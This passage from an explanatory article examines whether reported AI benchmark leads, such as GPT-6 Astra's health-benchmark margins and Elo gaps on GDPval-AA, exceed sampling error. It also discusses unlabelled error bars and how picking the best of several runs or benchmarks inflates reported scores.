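| Over Claude Fable 5, HealthBench Professional, release page | 2.5 | 525 | 29 |
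| Over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench Professional, release page | 2.9 | 525 | 34 |
| Over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench Professional, corrected | 4.2 | 525 | 49 |
| Over GPT-5.5, HealthBench Professional, corrected | 12.9 | 525 | 151 |
| Over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench, corrected | 1.3 | 5,000 | 47 |
| Over GPT-5.6 Sol, HealthBench Hard, corrected | 3.5 | 1,000 | 56 |

Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is clearly larger than the sampling error. It is also too large for the length correction to explain, since Astra is still 11.0 points ahead without the correction. The corrected lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably significant too, and the correction barely changes it because the two models' answers are almost equally long.

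The lead over Claude Fable 5 is less certain. With the corrected score, it rises from 2.5 to 3.8 points and is significant if the standard deviation is below 44. But the two models come from different companies, so any bias in the OpenAI judge toward OpenAI's models would not cancel out. If the standard deviation were 30 points and the choice of judge typically moved each model's score by 1 point (both invented figures), the margin of error would be 3.8 points, the same as the lead.

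The 1.3-point lead on HealthBench is probably larger than the sampling error, since the test has 5,000 prompts, but it is still hard to interpret. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling", meaning that the best models' scores are near the point where flaws in the test hide further progress. It found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. The 3.5-point lead on HealthBench Hard doesn't resolve this problem, because those 1,000 prompts are part of HealthBench.

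OpenAI gives no confidence intervals or statements of statistical significance for the health results, though it gives both elsewhere in the same document. It reports 95% confidence intervals for tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and it describes a drop in one image-safety score as not statistically significant.

Artificial Analysis has tested new models from other developers, and several of the gaps are clearly real. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 63 Elo points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on GDPval-AA, with a margin of error of about 32, and 112 points ahead on AA-Briefcase. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 133 points behind the GDPval-AA leader, far more than the margin of error. It was only 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, so those two models are tied.

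When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it was 130 points ahead of Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, equivalent to winning 68% of comparisons. But its lead over Claude Opus 5 was within the confidence interval, and the firm called the two "effectively tied" on AA-Briefcase, at 1694 and 1685. By late November, Fable 5.1 was 37 points ahead of Opus 5 on GDPval-AA, more than the margin of about 25. The firm had changed its method of fitting the ratings in the meantime, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a lead that is within the margin one month may prove real later.

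News reports can make an Elo gap harder to understand. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Claude Fable 5's rating of 1932 as "a significant jump" over Claude Opus 4.8. The technology site The Decoder reported the gap, 1932 against 1890, as a 2.2 percent increase. Percentages of an Elo rating have no meaning, because Artificial Analysis chooses the zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the increase to 1.5 percent without changing any result. The 42-point gap implies that Fable 5 would win 56 percent of comparisons with Opus 4.8.

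### Error bars without labels

A chart with error bars can also mislead if readers don't know what the bars show. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers often draw bars one standard error to either side of a score. Such a bar is about half as wide as a 95% interval and contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but many readers treat it as nearly certain to contain it.

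If the GDPval-AA results were plotted with bars of one standard error, Claude Opus 5.5's bar would run from 1853 to 1879 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 1826 to 1850. The bars wouldn't overlap, so Opus 5.5 would look clearly better, even though the 28-point gap is smaller than the 35 points needed to tell the models apart. When two bars of equal length just touch and the errors are independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals.

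Arawjo gives examples of how organisations report uncertainty. Google DeepMind reported accuracy with standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, published scores with a "range" it did not explain. The research group Epoch AI labelled its error bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. Arawjo found only one report with 95% confidence intervals, from METR, which evaluates AI models.

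Anthropic described its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves unclear whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. If the bootstrap resampled only the attempts at each problem, the bars would also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, preferably shaded to fade towards the edges so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp limit.

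### The best of many results

Even correct error bars don't account for selection. If a developer runs several equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score, that score will usually be too high. With k independent tries whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the expected result is

expected best score = true score + c × σ

where c depends on the number of tries:

| Tries | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
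|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

On the GPT-6 Astra release page, OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort settings, which control how long the model works on an answer. Suppose five settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented figure). Picking the best would add about 1.2 points, nearly half of the announced lead over Claude Fable 5. Most of this gain would cancel out if OpenAI tried as many settings for Claude Fable 5. If some settings are actually better than others, choosing the best one is reasonable because users can do the same.

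Selection among benchmarks has a similar effect. The release page lists about 40 results. If two equally good models took 40 independent tests, each would have a 64% chance of at least one win that was significant at the 5% level. An announcement that mentioned only that win would be misleading. But OpenAI also published Astra's losses, such as its 57.2% against Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

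Researchers rarely say in their papers how many variants they tried. By Anand's estimate of the noise in a 500-prompt pairwise test, the best of eight independent variants with no real improvement would typically show a gain of about 7 points. That matches the median win-rate gain in his survey, so a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't rule out that a gain of this size came from picking the best result.

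Developers can remove this inflation by choosing the best version, testing it again and publishing the second score, even if it is lower. New answers to the same prompts remove the luck in the original answers and verdicts. New prompts also remove any advantage that the chosen version gained from the first set.
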